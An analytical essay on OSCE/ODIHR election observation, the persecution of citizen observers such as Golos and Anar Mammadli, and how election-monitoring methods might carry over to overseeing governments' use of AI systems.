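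Kazakhstan chaired the OSCE in 2010, although ODIHR had never found that a Kazakh election fully met OSCE commitments. In 2004, members of the US Congress had objected that Kazakhstan wanted the chairmanship while signing a declaration against the OSCE's human rights work (Pryor, 2004, *Helsinki Commission Leadership Engages Heads of Nine CIS Countries*).

Unequal treatment has helped some of the former Soviet governments that complain about it, including those of Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. ODIHR cannot prevent this, because it does not decide what governments do with its reports. But a government that is sanctioned while its neighbour signs a gas deal has little reason to distinguish between ODIHR and the governments that use its reports.

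### Why not cover every country equally?

Observers are scarce, so it makes sense to send them where they are most likely to find problems. Suppose officials falsify 30 per cent of elections in one group of countries and 1 per cent in another (invented figures). Ten full missions to the first group would observe about three falsified elections, while ten to the second would probably observe none.

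It is hard to know which countries belong in which group. A needs assessment relies heavily on whether local people trust their elections, and they may be wrong. Before 2000, ODIHR assumed that established democracies could resolve their own election disputes. A country that nobody examines also has no record of faults, so it appears not to need observers. ODIHR carries out the assessments itself, so a government that gets 300 observers and suspects ODIHR of bias has to trust ODIHR's own judgment that they were needed.

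Equal coverage would avoid this, but it would take more observers. If each state elects a parliament every four years, and half of them also elect a president every five, the region holds about 20 national elections a year. ODIHR already observes almost that many. It observed its 300th election in October 2015 (ODIHR 2015), and its *400 Missions to Help Promote Democratic Elections across the OSCE Region* records the 400th mission in 2021, which works out to about 17 a year. Equal coverage would therefore need more observers mainly because every mission would be the same size. The table compares three rules, taking the 274 observers recommended for Armenia as a full mission and 12 experts as a small one.

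| Rule | People needed each year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A full mission to every election | About 5,500 | Most of them would watch elections that people already trust |
| Fifty observers at every election, the limit Russia proposed in 2007 | About 1,000 | Too few to judge the count in a large country with widespread fraud |
| Full missions to 8 elections and small teams to the other 12 | About 2,300 | Somebody has to choose the 8 |

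Evers reports that ODIHR had used over 30,000 observers by late 2006, or roughly 3,000 a year in its first decade of systematic observation. Sending full missions everywhere would take almost twice as many, and governments would have to pay for them.

ODIHR could reduce the distrust more cheaply. It could publish the same kind of statement, equally soon after the vote, for every election it attends, so that Germany's faults got as much attention as Armenia's. It could also occasionally pick a trusted country at random for a full mission. If that mission found serious problems, ODIHR would learn that its needs assessments were missing them.

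### Twelve American elections

Its observation of US elections was ODIHR's best evidence that it did not exempt powerful Western countries. The 2002 team concentrated on Florida. In 2004 the observers concluded that the presidential election had "mostly met" OSCE commitments. ODIHR reports that the OSCE had observed 12 US federal elections by the end of 2024, six of them midterms.

The American invitations also helped ODIHR elsewhere. A 2005 American diplomatic cable, published by Scoop, records that the United States invited the OSCE back for a follow-up visit after the 2004 election. ODIHR officials had told American diplomats several times that this was "an important precedent" for persuading other countries to do the same.

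Washington invited the observers, but they could not enter every polling station, because the states run American elections and some keep foreign observers out. In October 2012 Greg Abbott, then attorney general of Texas, warned that observers could be prosecuted for coming within 100 feet of a polling station's entrance. Iowa's chief election official made a similar threat. ODIHR's director, Janez Lenarčič, complained to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, and the mission went ahead.

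The restrictions on ODIHR's observers in the United States in 2012 were different from those that led it to cancel its missions to Russia in 2007 and 2008, although the decisions look inconsistent. Russia kept out the experts who were meant to follow the campaign, whereas observers in the United States could meet officials, parties and journalists freely. Limited access to polling stations also mattered less in 2012 because ODIHR had not planned to observe them systematically. It would have been a more serious problem for a mission of 500 observers, which ODIHR recommended in 2020, because they could not have visited a representative selection of polling stations across the country.

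The American states could cite the Copenhagen Document's exception for domestic law, but so could a Russian region that passed the same restrictions. ODIHR has asked the American states to change their laws, but the federal government cannot simply order them to do so.

### The invitation that did not come

*These international observers have monitored US elections for decades* (Cohen, 2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that the Trump administration had not invited the OSCE to observe the November midterms. A week later, ODIHR and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly confirmed this and called the decision "regrettable" and "not in line with the commitments" of 1990. They had wanted to examine how election rules had changed since 2024. *Europe security body says monitors not invited to U.S. elections* (CP24, 2026) reported that President Trump had tried to restrict mail ballots and that the Supreme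 Court had rejected the restrictions for the time being.

In October, White House spokesperson Lauren Bis defended the decision to exclude OSCE observers from the U.S. midterms, saying that "American elections will be administered, participated in, and observed by American citizens" and that no other nation had done more for freedom and representative government (Heilprin, 2026, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*). Her argument is about sovereignty and doesn't address how ODIHR works. The administration had also criticised the OSCE's election monitoring and demanded cuts to its budget.

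Bis's argument resembles one that the nine CIS presidents made in 2004, when they accused the OSCE of interfering in their internal affairs. According to Pryor, the leaders of the US Helsinki Commission, all members of Congress, replied that in Moscow in 1991 every participating State had declared human rights commitments to be "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating States". They added that the United States welcomed observers to its own election that November.

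The members of Congress also wrote that their commission had raised human rights concerns about NATO countries on 85 occasions since January 2003. This reply was weaker because it showed that an American body had criticised American allies, not that ODIHR had.

American citizens can observe much of an election themselves, and the country has independent courts and news media that Russia lacks, so less goes unseen when the United States refuses international observers than when Russia does. But many of the Americans who watch polling stations do so for a party, unlike ODIHR's observers. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had observed elections in Georgia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. She urged the administration to meet "the same standards that we would expect of any other democracy", according to the committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Condemns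 Unprecedented Move to Block International Observers* (2026).

### What the refusal does to the accusation

The United States was one of the 35 states that promised to invite election observers. The headline of Hindustan Times' *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms* (2026) groups it with two governments that Washington used to criticise for refusing observers.

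The refusal weakens the claim that ODIHR chooses to spare the West, because ODIHR wanted to observe the midterms and the American government prevented it. Putin's description of the OSCE as an instrument of foreign policy also becomes harder to believe. An office that served American interests would probably not have publicly accused the United States of breaking a commitment, especially in a year when the OSCE had just cut its budget to satisfy Washington.

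The American refusal to admit observers strengthens the claim about unequal consequences. The OSCE had no penalty to impose on the United States, and its members agreed on the next budget within four weeks of the midterms. The OSCE has no penalty for Russia's refusal either, but Russia already faced heavy sanctions for other reasons. A smaller state that wants to keep observers out can now cite the American example, and American diplomats will find it hard to object.

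ODIHR and the Parliamentary Assembly also described the two refusals differently. In August 2026 they said that Russia "continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern". In September they regretted "the absence of invitation" from the United States and recalled years of constructive cooperation. In both statements they called the refusal a breach of the Copenhagen commitments, and some difference in tone was fair, because Russia had refused observers before and the United States had not. If the United States sends no invitation in 2028 and 2030 either, and ODIHR does not call that a worrying pattern too, its critics will have a good example of a double standard.

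## What happens to citizens who monitor their own government?

Citizens can still monitor a government that keeps foreign observers out. The Copenhagen promise covers domestic observers too, and they have some advantages over foreigners. They need no visa, they speak the language, and they may know which polling official owes his job to the mayor. A large group can keep people in thousands of polling stations all day, and the Moscow field experiment suggests that they can deter fraud there. They are also still in the country between elections, when parliament changes the rules. But they live under the government they criticise, so it can punish them much more severely than by refusing accreditation.

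### Checking the count with a sample

Citizen observers can also check an official result independently. They pick polling stations at random from the full list and send someone to each one to stay for the count and report the totals. A statistician then compares the average with the result the election commission announces.

Suppose a group covers 1,000 stations of equal size, and a party's share typically differs from its average by 20 percentage points from one station to another (the standard deviation). The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

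1.96 × 20 / √1,000 ≈ 1.2

The estimate has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. A thousand stations may hold 800,000 ballots, but the margin depends mainly on the number of stations, because neighbours tend to vote alike. If the sample gives the ruling party 48 per cent and the commission announces 53, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the totals were probably changed after leaving the stations. If the commission announces 48.8, the sample gives no reason to doubt it.

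The method only checks whether officials added up the votes correctly. If they stuff the ballot boxes before the count, the sample reproduces the false result. The method can also mislead if officials throw observers out. Suppose observers are thrown out of 100 of the 1,000 stations, and the ruling party officially gets 80 per cent at those stations and 50 per cent elsewhere. The observers would report 50 per cent for the party and the commission would report 53, even if the commission had added everything up correctly. A group therefore has to publish how many stations it missed. It also has to get its own arithmetic right. Georgia's main election watchdog, the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED), had to correct its estimate for the 2020 parliamentary election weeks after the vote, which gave the ruling party an easy way to attack it.

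### How Russia closed Golos

Golos was Russia's main citizen observer group. Founded in 2000, it trained observers and ran a hotline for reporting violations, according to The Moscow Times' *Election Monitor Grigory Melkonyants Sentenced to 5 Years for Undesirable Affiliation* (2025).

In 2012 Russia adopted a foreign-agent law, which required NGOs that took foreign money and engaged in "political activity" to register as foreign agents, a term that suggests spying. The election-monitoring group Golos refused to register. In April 2013 a Moscow court fined it 300,000 roubles, then about $10,000, over a Norwegian human rights group's prize money, which Golos said it had turned down. The justice ministry put Golos on the register in 2014.

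Golos's members carried on as an unregistered movement, which the law did not cover until parliament extended it in December 2020. The ministry listed Golos in August 2021, a month before a parliamentary election, and in September it also listed some 20 of its members and coordinators individually. Those individuals then had to label their public posts and report their income and spending to the state.

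That same month Russia declared the European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations (ENEMO) "undesirable", as The Kyiv Independent's *Russian election monitor sentenced to 5 years over undesirable links* (2025) notes. Russian law makes it a crime to organise such a group's activities. In August 2023 police arrested Grigory Melkonyants, Golos's co-chair, and prosecutors argued that Golos was a division of ENEMO.

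The evidence for this was poor. According to Melkonyants's associates, an older legal entity, the Golos Association, had taken part in ENEMO, but a court liquidated it in 2020, a year before Russia banned the network. The defence also had a letter in which ENEMO's director said that Golos had never been a member. sakharov.fr's *The Moscow City Court has upheld the conviction of Grigory Melkonyants* (2025) reports that Russia's justice ministry had no information about any ENEMO units in the country. On 14 May 2025 a Moscow court nevertheless sentenced Melkonyants to five years in prison and barred him from public activity for nine years after that.

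On 8 July 2025 Golos announced that it was shutting down because of the sentence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian voter rights organisation Golos to shut its doors* (2025). Convicting one person was enough to close the national network, because if running Golos counted as running ENEMO, anyone who took part in Golos's work could be prosecuted next.

The Moscow City Court upheld the sentence that December. In September 2026 a higher court postponed Melkonyants' next appeal and returned the case to the trial court because the authorities had not shown him the full case file, according to Caucasian Knot's *The Cassation Court postponed the consideration of Grigory Melkonyants' case* (2026). His sentence still stood, and he was in custody in the northern region of Komi. Each day in pre-trial detention counts as a day and a half of his sentence, according to Meduza's *Moscow court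 sentences Russian election monitor Grigory Melkonyants to five years* (2025). If that rate applied until the December ruling, his term should end around June 2027.

### Anar Mammadli's two arrests

Azerbaijan has twice imprisoned its best-known citizen observer, Anar Mammadli, who chairs the Election Monitoring and Democracy Studies Center (EMDS). The authorities first arrested him in December 2013, after he had criticised the presidential election that PACE's observers praised. In May 2014 a court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison. PACE gave him its Václav Havel Human Rights Prize that September, while he was still in prison.

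Mammadli left prison in March 2016 under a presidential pardon. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights held that the real purpose of his detention had been "to silence and punish" him for monitoring elections. Azerbaijan paid him compensation but never quashed the conviction.

The government had also made it impossible for him to run a registered organisation, cancelling the registration of his first group in 2008 and refusing to register EMDS in 2009. The Strasbourg court ruled against both decisions, in 2021 and 2023. Mammadli (2025) says in *Defense Statement of Anar Mammadli* that the government assured the Council of Europe in 2022 that registration was voluntary and that unregistered NGOs could work freely. Prosecutors later based their case against him on EMDS's work without registration.

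On 7 April 2024 EMDS published a critical report on that February's presidential election. On 29 April masked men seized Mammadli while he was going to collect his son from a class. The charges eventually included smuggling, money laundering and tax evasion. By his account, the indictment cited 19 trips abroad as evidence of smuggling and alleged that a Swedish organisation had paid him $12,000. He said the agreed fee was €600 and that he never received it. He also argued that failing to register a grant is only an administrative offence and that grants are exempt from tax.

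This account comes from the defendant. The government told UN experts that the case was about smuggling and money laundering and that it had respected his rights. A fair trial would have tested both accounts, but Amnesty International, quoted by the global citizen observer network GNDEM (2026), said the court refused to let the defence question key witnesses.

On 7 September 2026 the court sentenced Mammadli to 13 years in prison. His co-defendant, Anar Abdullayev, got 12 (Human Rights Watch, *Azerbaijani Election Monitor Sentenced after Unfair Trial*, 2026). Mammadli's lawyers at the European Human Rights Advocacy Centre give his sentence as 13 years and three months (Matthews, *Anar Mammadli’s imprisonment is unlawful, politically motivated and in clear retaliation*, 2026). After the verdict he remained in a Baku detention centre and planned to appeal, according to Front Line Defenders'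 *Human rights defender Anar Mammadli sentenced to 13 years in prison*.

Azerbaijan gives the same treatment to people who monitor other parts of the state. On 12 November a court gave long prison terms to two activists linked to Meclis.info, a site that monitors parliament, again on financial charges (Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Jails Parliamentary Watchdog Activists* (2026)).

### Belarus and Georgia

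In Belarus, the human rights group Viasna helped run a campaign called Human Rights Defenders for Free Elections. In July 2021 the authorities detained Viasna's founder, Ales Bialiatski, its deputy chairman, Valiantsin Stefanovich, and the campaign's coordinator, Uladzimir Labkovich. Bialiatski won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022. In March 2023 a Minsk court sentenced him to 10 years in prison, Stefanovich to nine and Labkovich to seven, according to Human Rights House Foundation's *Freedom for Belarusian political prisoners*.

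All three are now free, but Stefanovich at least can hardly return to Belarus to observe an election. Belarus released Bialiatski and Labkovich on 13 December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Minsk Freed Some* (2025). It freed Stefanovich on 19 March 2026, along with Marfa Rabkova, who had coordinated Viasna's volunteers, and 248 other prisoners. Nasha Niva (2026) reports that Belarus took Stefanovich to Lithuania without documents and that he later joined his family in Warsaw.

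Georgia's government relied more on restricting watchdogs' access to money. A law of May 2024 required organisations that got more than a fifth of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Most of the leading watchdogs refused. In 2025 parliament added a foreign-agent law with prison terms of up to five years, and required foreign donors to get the government's approval for grants. In late August 2025, about five weeks before the local elections, prosecutors had the bank accounts of seven NGOs frozen, including ISFED's. The prosecutors said they were investigating sabotage linked to street protests. A group whose accounts are frozen can't easily train observers or pay their travel costs, even if none of its staff has committed an offence.

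### From paperwork to prison

Most of the measures used against these groups look like ordinary regulation. They do more harm together because each makes the next easier to impose.

| Step | What the government does | How it prepares the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Refuses to register a group, or cancels its registration | The group has no lawful way to receive grants, so its income looks suspicious |
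| Labelling | Lists the group or its members as foreign agents | Partners keep their distance, and special duties apply |
| Reporting duties | Demands frequent accounts, audits and a label on every publication | Each missed form or label is an offence, and repeated offences can become crimes |
| Bans on election work | Stops listed people from standing, or independent groups from appointing observers | Observers have to work informally or through parties, so officials can call them partisan |
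| Criminal charges | Prosecutes leaders for tax evasion, smuggling or banned foreign links | Other members leave, or the group closes |

Governments can skip some of these steps. Azerbaijan did not need a foreign-agent label to imprison Mammadli, because it had denied his group registration and restricted foreign grants. Russia used nearly all of the steps. Its law lets parties, candidates and official "public chambers" appoint observers, but does not let independent groups like Golos do so. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly and ODIHR noted in August 2026 that Russia has since barred "foreign agents" from standing for election and made it harder for candidates and parties to appoint representatives at polling stations.

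### What the courts and the Venice Commission say

In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), a case brought by 73 organisations, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia's foreign-agent law violated freedom of association. The judges found the definition of "political activity" too vague for an NGO to know what it covered. They also rejected the assumption that foreign-funded organisations must be under foreign control. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the court reached a similar conclusion about later versions of the law, which also covered journalists and other individuals.

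These rulings came too late to help Golos. The first was issued nine years after Golos was first fined, when Russia had already left the Council of Europe. The rulings are more useful as a warning to countries that are still members, including Georgia.

The Venice Commission advised Russia in 2021 to abandon its special rules for foreign agents. It objected to the stigmatising label, the vague definitions and the heavy penalties. On 21 May 2024 it strongly recommended that Georgia repeal its new law, for much the same reasons. Georgia's parliament overrode the president's veto of the law a week later.

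### The argument about foreign interference

Governments defend these laws on the reasonable grounds that foreign states do interfere in elections and that voters should know who pays the people trying to influence them. ODIHR itself reported open Russian pressure on voters in Armenia in 2026. Citizen observers also depend on foreign money. Mammadli told the court that in twenty years he had never found enough funding inside Azerbaijan for independent observation, which he blamed partly on laws that make it nearly impossible for NGOs to collect donations from citizens. A government that cuts off domestic funding creates much of the dependence on foreign money that it then complains about.

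Georgia's government says its 2025 law copies the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The American law generally requires evidence that someone acts at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control, and a grant alone is not enough. Georgia adopted the wording without the decades of American practice that limit how officials apply it. Even in the United States, critics consider the act too broad.

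Narrower rules could deal with covert influence. A state can ban foreign donations to parties and candidates, as many do. It can require all paid lobbyists to register, whether the money is foreign or domestic. It can ask NGOs to publish their large grants, without labeling them and with modest fines for mistakes. In a 2019 report on how associations are funded, the Venice Commission accepted that states may sometimes require disclosure, for instance from lobbyists, but held that transparency is not a sufficient aim by itself. Under these rules, ISFED would have to disclose its American and European donors, but it could still send observers to polling stations.

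Foreign funding also matters less when outsiders can check a group's work. If the group publishes its sample and the totals from each polling station, the election commission can point out any wrong figure, no matter who paid for the observation.

### Did international bodies protect the people they relied on?

International bodies mostly responded with letters, public appeals and formal decisions. UN experts wrote to Azerbaijan about Mammadli in June 2024 and raised his case publicly in May 2025. PACE's rapporteur on political prisoners called for his release in April 2026, according to newdosh.media's *The Assembly of the Council of Europe called on the Azerbaijani authorities* (2026). The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, adopted more than 20 decisions between 2020 and September 2025 on the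 group of cases that includes his.

The committee can also begin infringement proceedings, as it did in 2017 over Ilgar Mammadov, an Azerbaijani opposition politician. A court released Mammadov the next year, and Azerbaijan's Supreme Court quashed his conviction in 2020. Mammadli's conviction stayed on his record, and prosecutors used it in the second case. Mammadli told the committee in October 2025 that Azerbaijan's failure to comply with the 2018 judgment had allowed the security forces to bring heavier charges, according to Caucasian Knot's *The UN Special Rapporteur called for the release of Azerbaijani human rights*.

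The OSCE's record has also disappointed many NGOs. The Civic Solidarity Platform, a network of more than 100 of them, complained in its *Outcome Documents of the OSCE Parallel Civil Society Conference 2025* (2025) that the OSCE's engagement with civil society was often merely symbolic. It asked ODIHR to respond more vigorously when governments restrict NGOs, which ODIHR can do without consensus among the OSCE's participating states.

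Bargaining by a powerful government achieved more for the Belarusians. Belarus released 250 prisoners in March 2026 as part of a deal with the United States, according to Amnesty International's *Welcome Release of 250 Political Prisoners Must Not Be Mistaken for Justice* (2026). Amnesty objects to trading in people's freedom, and such deals may encourage a government to arrest more people to trade later. But without the deal, Stefanovich would have faced several more years in prison.

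Working with international bodies may also have put some observers in greater danger. Mammadli spoke at UN and OSCE events in March 2024, weeks before his arrest (Human Rights House Foundation's *Freedom for Anar Mammadli*). UN experts feared that the case was a reprisal for his contact with the UN (UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *UN experts alarmed by year-long arbitrary detention of Azerbaijani human rights defender* (2025)). But EMDS had just criticised the election, and Azerbaijan had been arresting journalists and activists since November 2023, so Mammadli would probably have been a target even without those appearances.

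There is better evidence that foreign contacts give prosecutors something to charge people with. Prosecutors charged Melkonyants only with having a link to an international network. Stefanovich had served on OSCE election missions, though his charges concerned smuggling and financing protests. According to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, Belarus declared an association of exiled human rights lawyers "extremist" in August 2025, so its members now risk prosecution for helping people complain to international bodies. Russia has declared the Human Rights House Foundation, which campaigns for Mammadli, "undesirable".

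An international monitor can protect an individual source by leaving out the name. Anonymity is not an option for a group like Golos or EMDS, which has to recruit volunteers openly and publish its methods for its findings to be credible.

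## Where does the comparison with AI fail, and what carries over?

Golos could train thousands of volunteers because anyone can learn what should happen at a polling station, but nobody can volunteer to watch a police database. Elections are easier to monitor than state AI in several other ways. The table includes a judgment on whether each difference is one of degree, which money or better methods could narrow, or one of kind, which they could not.

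| Feature | Elections | State use of AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A public date, known months ahead | Changes at any time, often unannounced | Degree |
| Pace | Rules change over years | Systems change over months | Degree |
| Standard | The Copenhagen Document | Human rights law covers parts of it | Kind for now, but governments could write one |
| Witnesses | Thousands of officials and party agents | Perhaps a handful of insiders | Degree, but very large |
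| Incentives | Honest governments gain from being watched | Honest governments may want secrecy too | Degree for benefits, kind for intelligence work |
| Access | Polling stations that observers can enter | Classified systems and suppliers' trade secrets | Kind |

### Timing, pace and standards

Journalists and foreign ministries want election observers' verdict the day after a vote. A report on a police database has no such audience waiting for it. But observers have always had to look beyond election day. Hungary's parliament redrew the constituencies more than a year before the 2026 vote, and ODIHR had to judge the new boundaries from the map and the law. A monitor of state AI would do this kind of work continuously, and could time its reports to coincide with a budget, a large contract or a vote on a surveillance law.

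Pace is a bigger problem. In July 2021, journalists, NGOs and researchers published a report based on a list of around 50,000 phone numbers that governments may have targeted with Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone (European Parliament, 2023). The Venice Commission adopted its report on spyware in December 2024, almost three and a half years later. A police force could have replaced its software several times in that time. The Commission can write an urgent opinion in two weeks, but it has to work somewhat less carefully to do so.

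Parliaments can reduce the problem by giving new powers an expiry date. In 2020, Sweden allowed its police to use spyware under a law due to lapse in March 2025. An official inquiry therefore had to review the law in 2023. It found that the police had used the power more than expected and recommended making it permanent.

A monitor also needs a standard to measure governments against. Some existing rules apply to AI unchanged. For instance, the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life whether a person or a program reads someone's letters. Other rules are new, such as the one in the Venice Commission's *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024) that officials should not remove anyone from the electoral register by automated processing alone, unless the person consents or the law provides suitable safeguards.

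No government has promised to keep enough people in its police, army and civil service to block an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out. The loss of this check makes AI-enabled concentration of power different from older kinds, but today a monitor that criticised a government for it would be applying the monitor's own standard. Governments could agree on a shared standard, as they did for elections in 1990, though it would probably be harder, because in 1990 most of them could copy rules that established democracies already followed.

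### Fewer people who know

Rigging an election at polling stations takes many helpers. Suppose, for illustration, that each person involved independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fraud. If it takes 300 polling officials, the probability that at least one of them talks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If five engineers can do equivalent damage by changing software, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

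Rival parties also have equally strong reasons to look for fraud at polling stations and for political bias in a police AI system. They can send agents to most polling stations, but there is no similar place where agents could observe the police system.

Victims can replace some of the missing witnesses. A pensioner notices when a payment stops, and can complain. But a journalist may never find out that the police have read her messages, and spyware is designed to stay hidden.

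### Would an honest government let a monitor in?

Hyde's theory assumes that inviting observers does very little harm to an honest government. Opening up a police system does more harm, because criminals and foreign spies could learn how to evade it. Call this harm *S* and include it in the earlier illustrative calculation, keeping the original numbers. Inviting a monitor is then worth 9.1 − *S* to an honest government with a 5 per cent chance of condemnation, and −0.8 − *S* to a cheating government with a 60 per cent chance. Refusing is worth −4 to either government.

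The cheating government refuses once *S* is above 3.2, and the honest one once *S* is above 13.1. For a system that needs little secrecy, such as one that processes benefits, both governments would invite the monitor. If the need for secrecy is moderate, only the honest government would invite it, so an invitation would be better evidence of honesty than it now is in elections. If the need is very high, both would refuse, so a refusal wouldn't help distinguish the honest government from the cheating one.

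These numbers depend on other governments rewarding those that let a monitor in and penalising those that do not. At present nobody does either, so even an honest government has little reason to accept the risk.

### Software has already made elections harder to watch

Access is the clearest difference in kind between observing elections and monitoring governments' use of AI. More observers or better training would not get a monitor into a classified system. Access is even harder when a private company supplies the system, because the company also has trade secrets to protect. An official Dutch evaluation found that police had used their legal power to hack devices in 26 criminal investigations between March 2019 and March 2021, mostly with a commercial tool whose name is still not public.

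Elections involve some of this secrecy too, as the closed data entry in Armenia showed. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge, and found that the voting computers used in 2005 did not allow this.

In 2013, ODIHR published a handbook on observing new voting technologies. Its observers look at who tested the software, what outsiders may inspect and whether anyone can check the result by other means, such as a paper record. They do not certify the software themselves. This approach suits a benefits system fairly well, because the system's decisions leave records that people can check against the rules. It does not suit a system that ranks people by how dangerous they are, because there is no independent record of this to check the ranking against.

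### An invented case

Suppose a country's government has a narrow majority and faces an election in two years. The police have bought a system that combines phone records, camera footage and social media posts to rank people by how likely they are to cause disorder. The benefits agency uses AI to decide which claimants to investigate, and payments stop automatically if a claimant doesn't reply. AI agents now do most of the work of the licensing and tax offices, which have cut their staff from 9,000 to 3,500.

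Every change had a sensible justification. The police were short of staff, benefit fraud was expensive and business permits took months. A monitor wants to know whether the government could use these AI systems against the opposition, and whether it already does. To find out, the monitor tries each step of an ODIHR election observation mission.

| Step | Benefits agency | Licensing and tax offices | Police |
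|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Works | Works | Fails |
| Needs assessment | Works | Works | Needs contracts, budgets and laws instead of interviews |
| Long-term presence | Works, mainly at appeal hearings | Needs testimony from former staff | Needs court cases |
| Sampling | Works better than at polling stations | Needs test applications | Fails |
| Preliminary statement | Needs a date | Needs a date | Can mostly report only what the monitor did not see |

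**Invitation.** The government has never promised to invite such a monitor, so it can choose what to show. It opens the benefits agency and the two offices, and offers a half-day presentation at police headquarters. The monitor then faces much the same dilemma as ODIHR did in 2021, when Russia offered places for 50 observers. If the monitor accepts, the government can announce that outsiders have examined its use of AI.

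For the needs assessment, the monitor's staff spend a few days meeting ministers, opposition parties, judges, trade unions and suppliers. These meetings work less well than in Armenia, where everyone knew an election was coming, because people can't worry about a system they have never heard of. The staff therefore start with documents. For example, the budget might show that police spending on software has tripled, a procurement notice might name the supplier, and a decree from last spring might let the police obtain phone records without a judge's approval. But many countries exempt security contracts from publication, so there may be no procurement notice.

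Long-term observers can sit in on benefit appeals for months and see which mistakes recur. They can also follow the trials of protesters, where prosecutors may have to explain how the police identified a defendant. In Spain, for example, a Barcelona court investigating the use of Pegasus against Catalan politicians asked the government to declassify the decision in which a Supreme Court judge had authorised the surveillance. The government declassified part of it in January 2024, but the case file stayed secret.

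Former licensing officers can tell the monitor whether they ever refused a minister's request, and who could refuse one now. Withholding their names will protect most of them, because thousands of people have left, but it would not protect an engineer who talked about the police system, because only five engineers know how it works.

**Sampling.** The benefits agency has a complete list of claimants, so the monitor can draw a truly random sample, which ODIHR rarely gets. Suppose it picks 1,000 claimants in towns the government's party runs and 1,000 in towns the opposition runs. The agency has investigated 6 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second. The margin of error for the difference is

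1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.023

The gap is 3 percentage points, give or take 2.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But it may arise because opposition towns are poorer or have more of the claims that the system treats as risky. The monitor could test whether the town itself matters by running pairs of invented claims that are identical except for the claimant's town. It could also run pairs of invented permit applications that differ only in which party the business donates to.

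The monitor can't sample the police system in the same way, because it has no list of the people the system has ranked. And if the government knows that outsiders are sampling benefit files, it can leave those alone and target opponents through the police, just as party agents in Ghana moved to registration centres that had no observers. The supplier may also update the benefits model in the meantime, so the monitor has to record which version made each decision. Otherwise its findings could be accurate but describe a system that is no longer in use.

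The monitor decides to publish its preliminary statement just before parliament debates the budget. It has detailed findings on benefits and permits but almost none on the police. If it leads with the detailed findings, the government will quote them and ignore the rest. It could lead with what the police refused to show, but then most of its evidence would get little attention.

The monitor has learned most about the systems the government was most willing to show. Its best evidence about the police is the decree on phone records, a public document it could have read without an invitation.

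### Legal review carries over best

The Venice Commission has already reviewed the law on spyware, a technology that governments use in secret. The president of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) requested the report, *Rule of law and human rights compliant regulation of spyware* (2024), so the review did not need the consent of any government that used spyware. PACE had earlier urged Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and Azerbaijan to investigate possible abuses and inform the Commission within three months about their use of spyware, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for investigations*.

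For the report, the Venice Commission asked seven questions about each country:

1. Does the law allow spyware, and how does it define it?
2. Are there specific rules for it, or only general rules on surveillance?
3. What data may the authorities collect with it?
4. Has there been an official evaluation of whether it is needed?
5. Who authorises targeted surveillance?
6. Who oversees the security services, and can the overseers issue binding orders?
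7. Do people learn afterwards that they were under surveillance, and what can they do about it?

Reviewers can answer these questions without seeing the software, and nearly all of the questions would apply to the police system in the invented case. A review of AI would need to ask at least one more: which officials can still refuse or stop an action, and what happens to them if they do? Part of the answer is in civil service law and staffing rules, which are usually public.

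The answers show how little even well-placed lawyers can find out. On the fourth question, 14 of the 40 country entries the Venice Commission collected are blank or marked "N/A", including those for France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Commission's members supplied the information and its secretariat added to it from open sources, so a blank does not mean that a government refused to answer. Many other entries record either no evaluation or none that the member knew of. The most informative answers, such as the Dutch and Swedish ones, relied on domestic inquiries.

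Legal review can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it. In December 2019, Austria's Constitutional Court struck down a spyware law that had not yet taken effect, partly because it did not guarantee effective and independent oversight. Tošić (2026), in *The Negation of Human Rights Under the Pretext of “Security”*, describes this case and Serbia's, where the law normally requires a court order for secret surveillance, with a named target and a time limit. A review of Serbia's statutes alone would have been fairly favorable, yet there are documented cases of spyware aimed at Serbian journalists and activists, and nobody has been held responsible.

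Tošić concludes that Serbia should ban spyware altogether, because a tool that copies everything on a phone can't meet the legal requirement to collect only what is necessary. If that is right, a review that proposes better safeguards could make an unacceptable practice look respectable. This concern applies less to most government AI, which has many legitimate uses, but a monitor should still be able to recommend a ban.

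The Venice Commission comes closer to the subject of state AI power in its 2024 declaration. It warns that the authorities may use AI to control what opposition parties do while leaving the governing parties alone. It recommends that people be able to challenge an election authority's choice of an AI tool and the individual decisions that follow from it. It also recommends that laws set out how far observers may examine algorithms, and that observer missions consider adding specialists.

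When security reasons limit public access, the Venice Commission recommends an independent audit with published conclusions. This is probably the declaration's most useful idea for other government systems, because it gives the public some information about software it can't inspect. But the declaration doesn't specify who should choose the auditor. A government that has brought in friendly election observers could just as easily hire a friendly auditor, and the audit would be harder for outsiders to check than an observer's account of a polling station.

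The declaration covers only elections and is not binding. The police and the benefits agency in the invented case would fall largely outside it, even if they weakened the opposition more than the election authority did.

### What would existing instruments give a monitor?

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty that deals directly with the problem, and is AI's nearest equivalent to the Copenhagen Document. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Article 5 requires states to take measures to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges.

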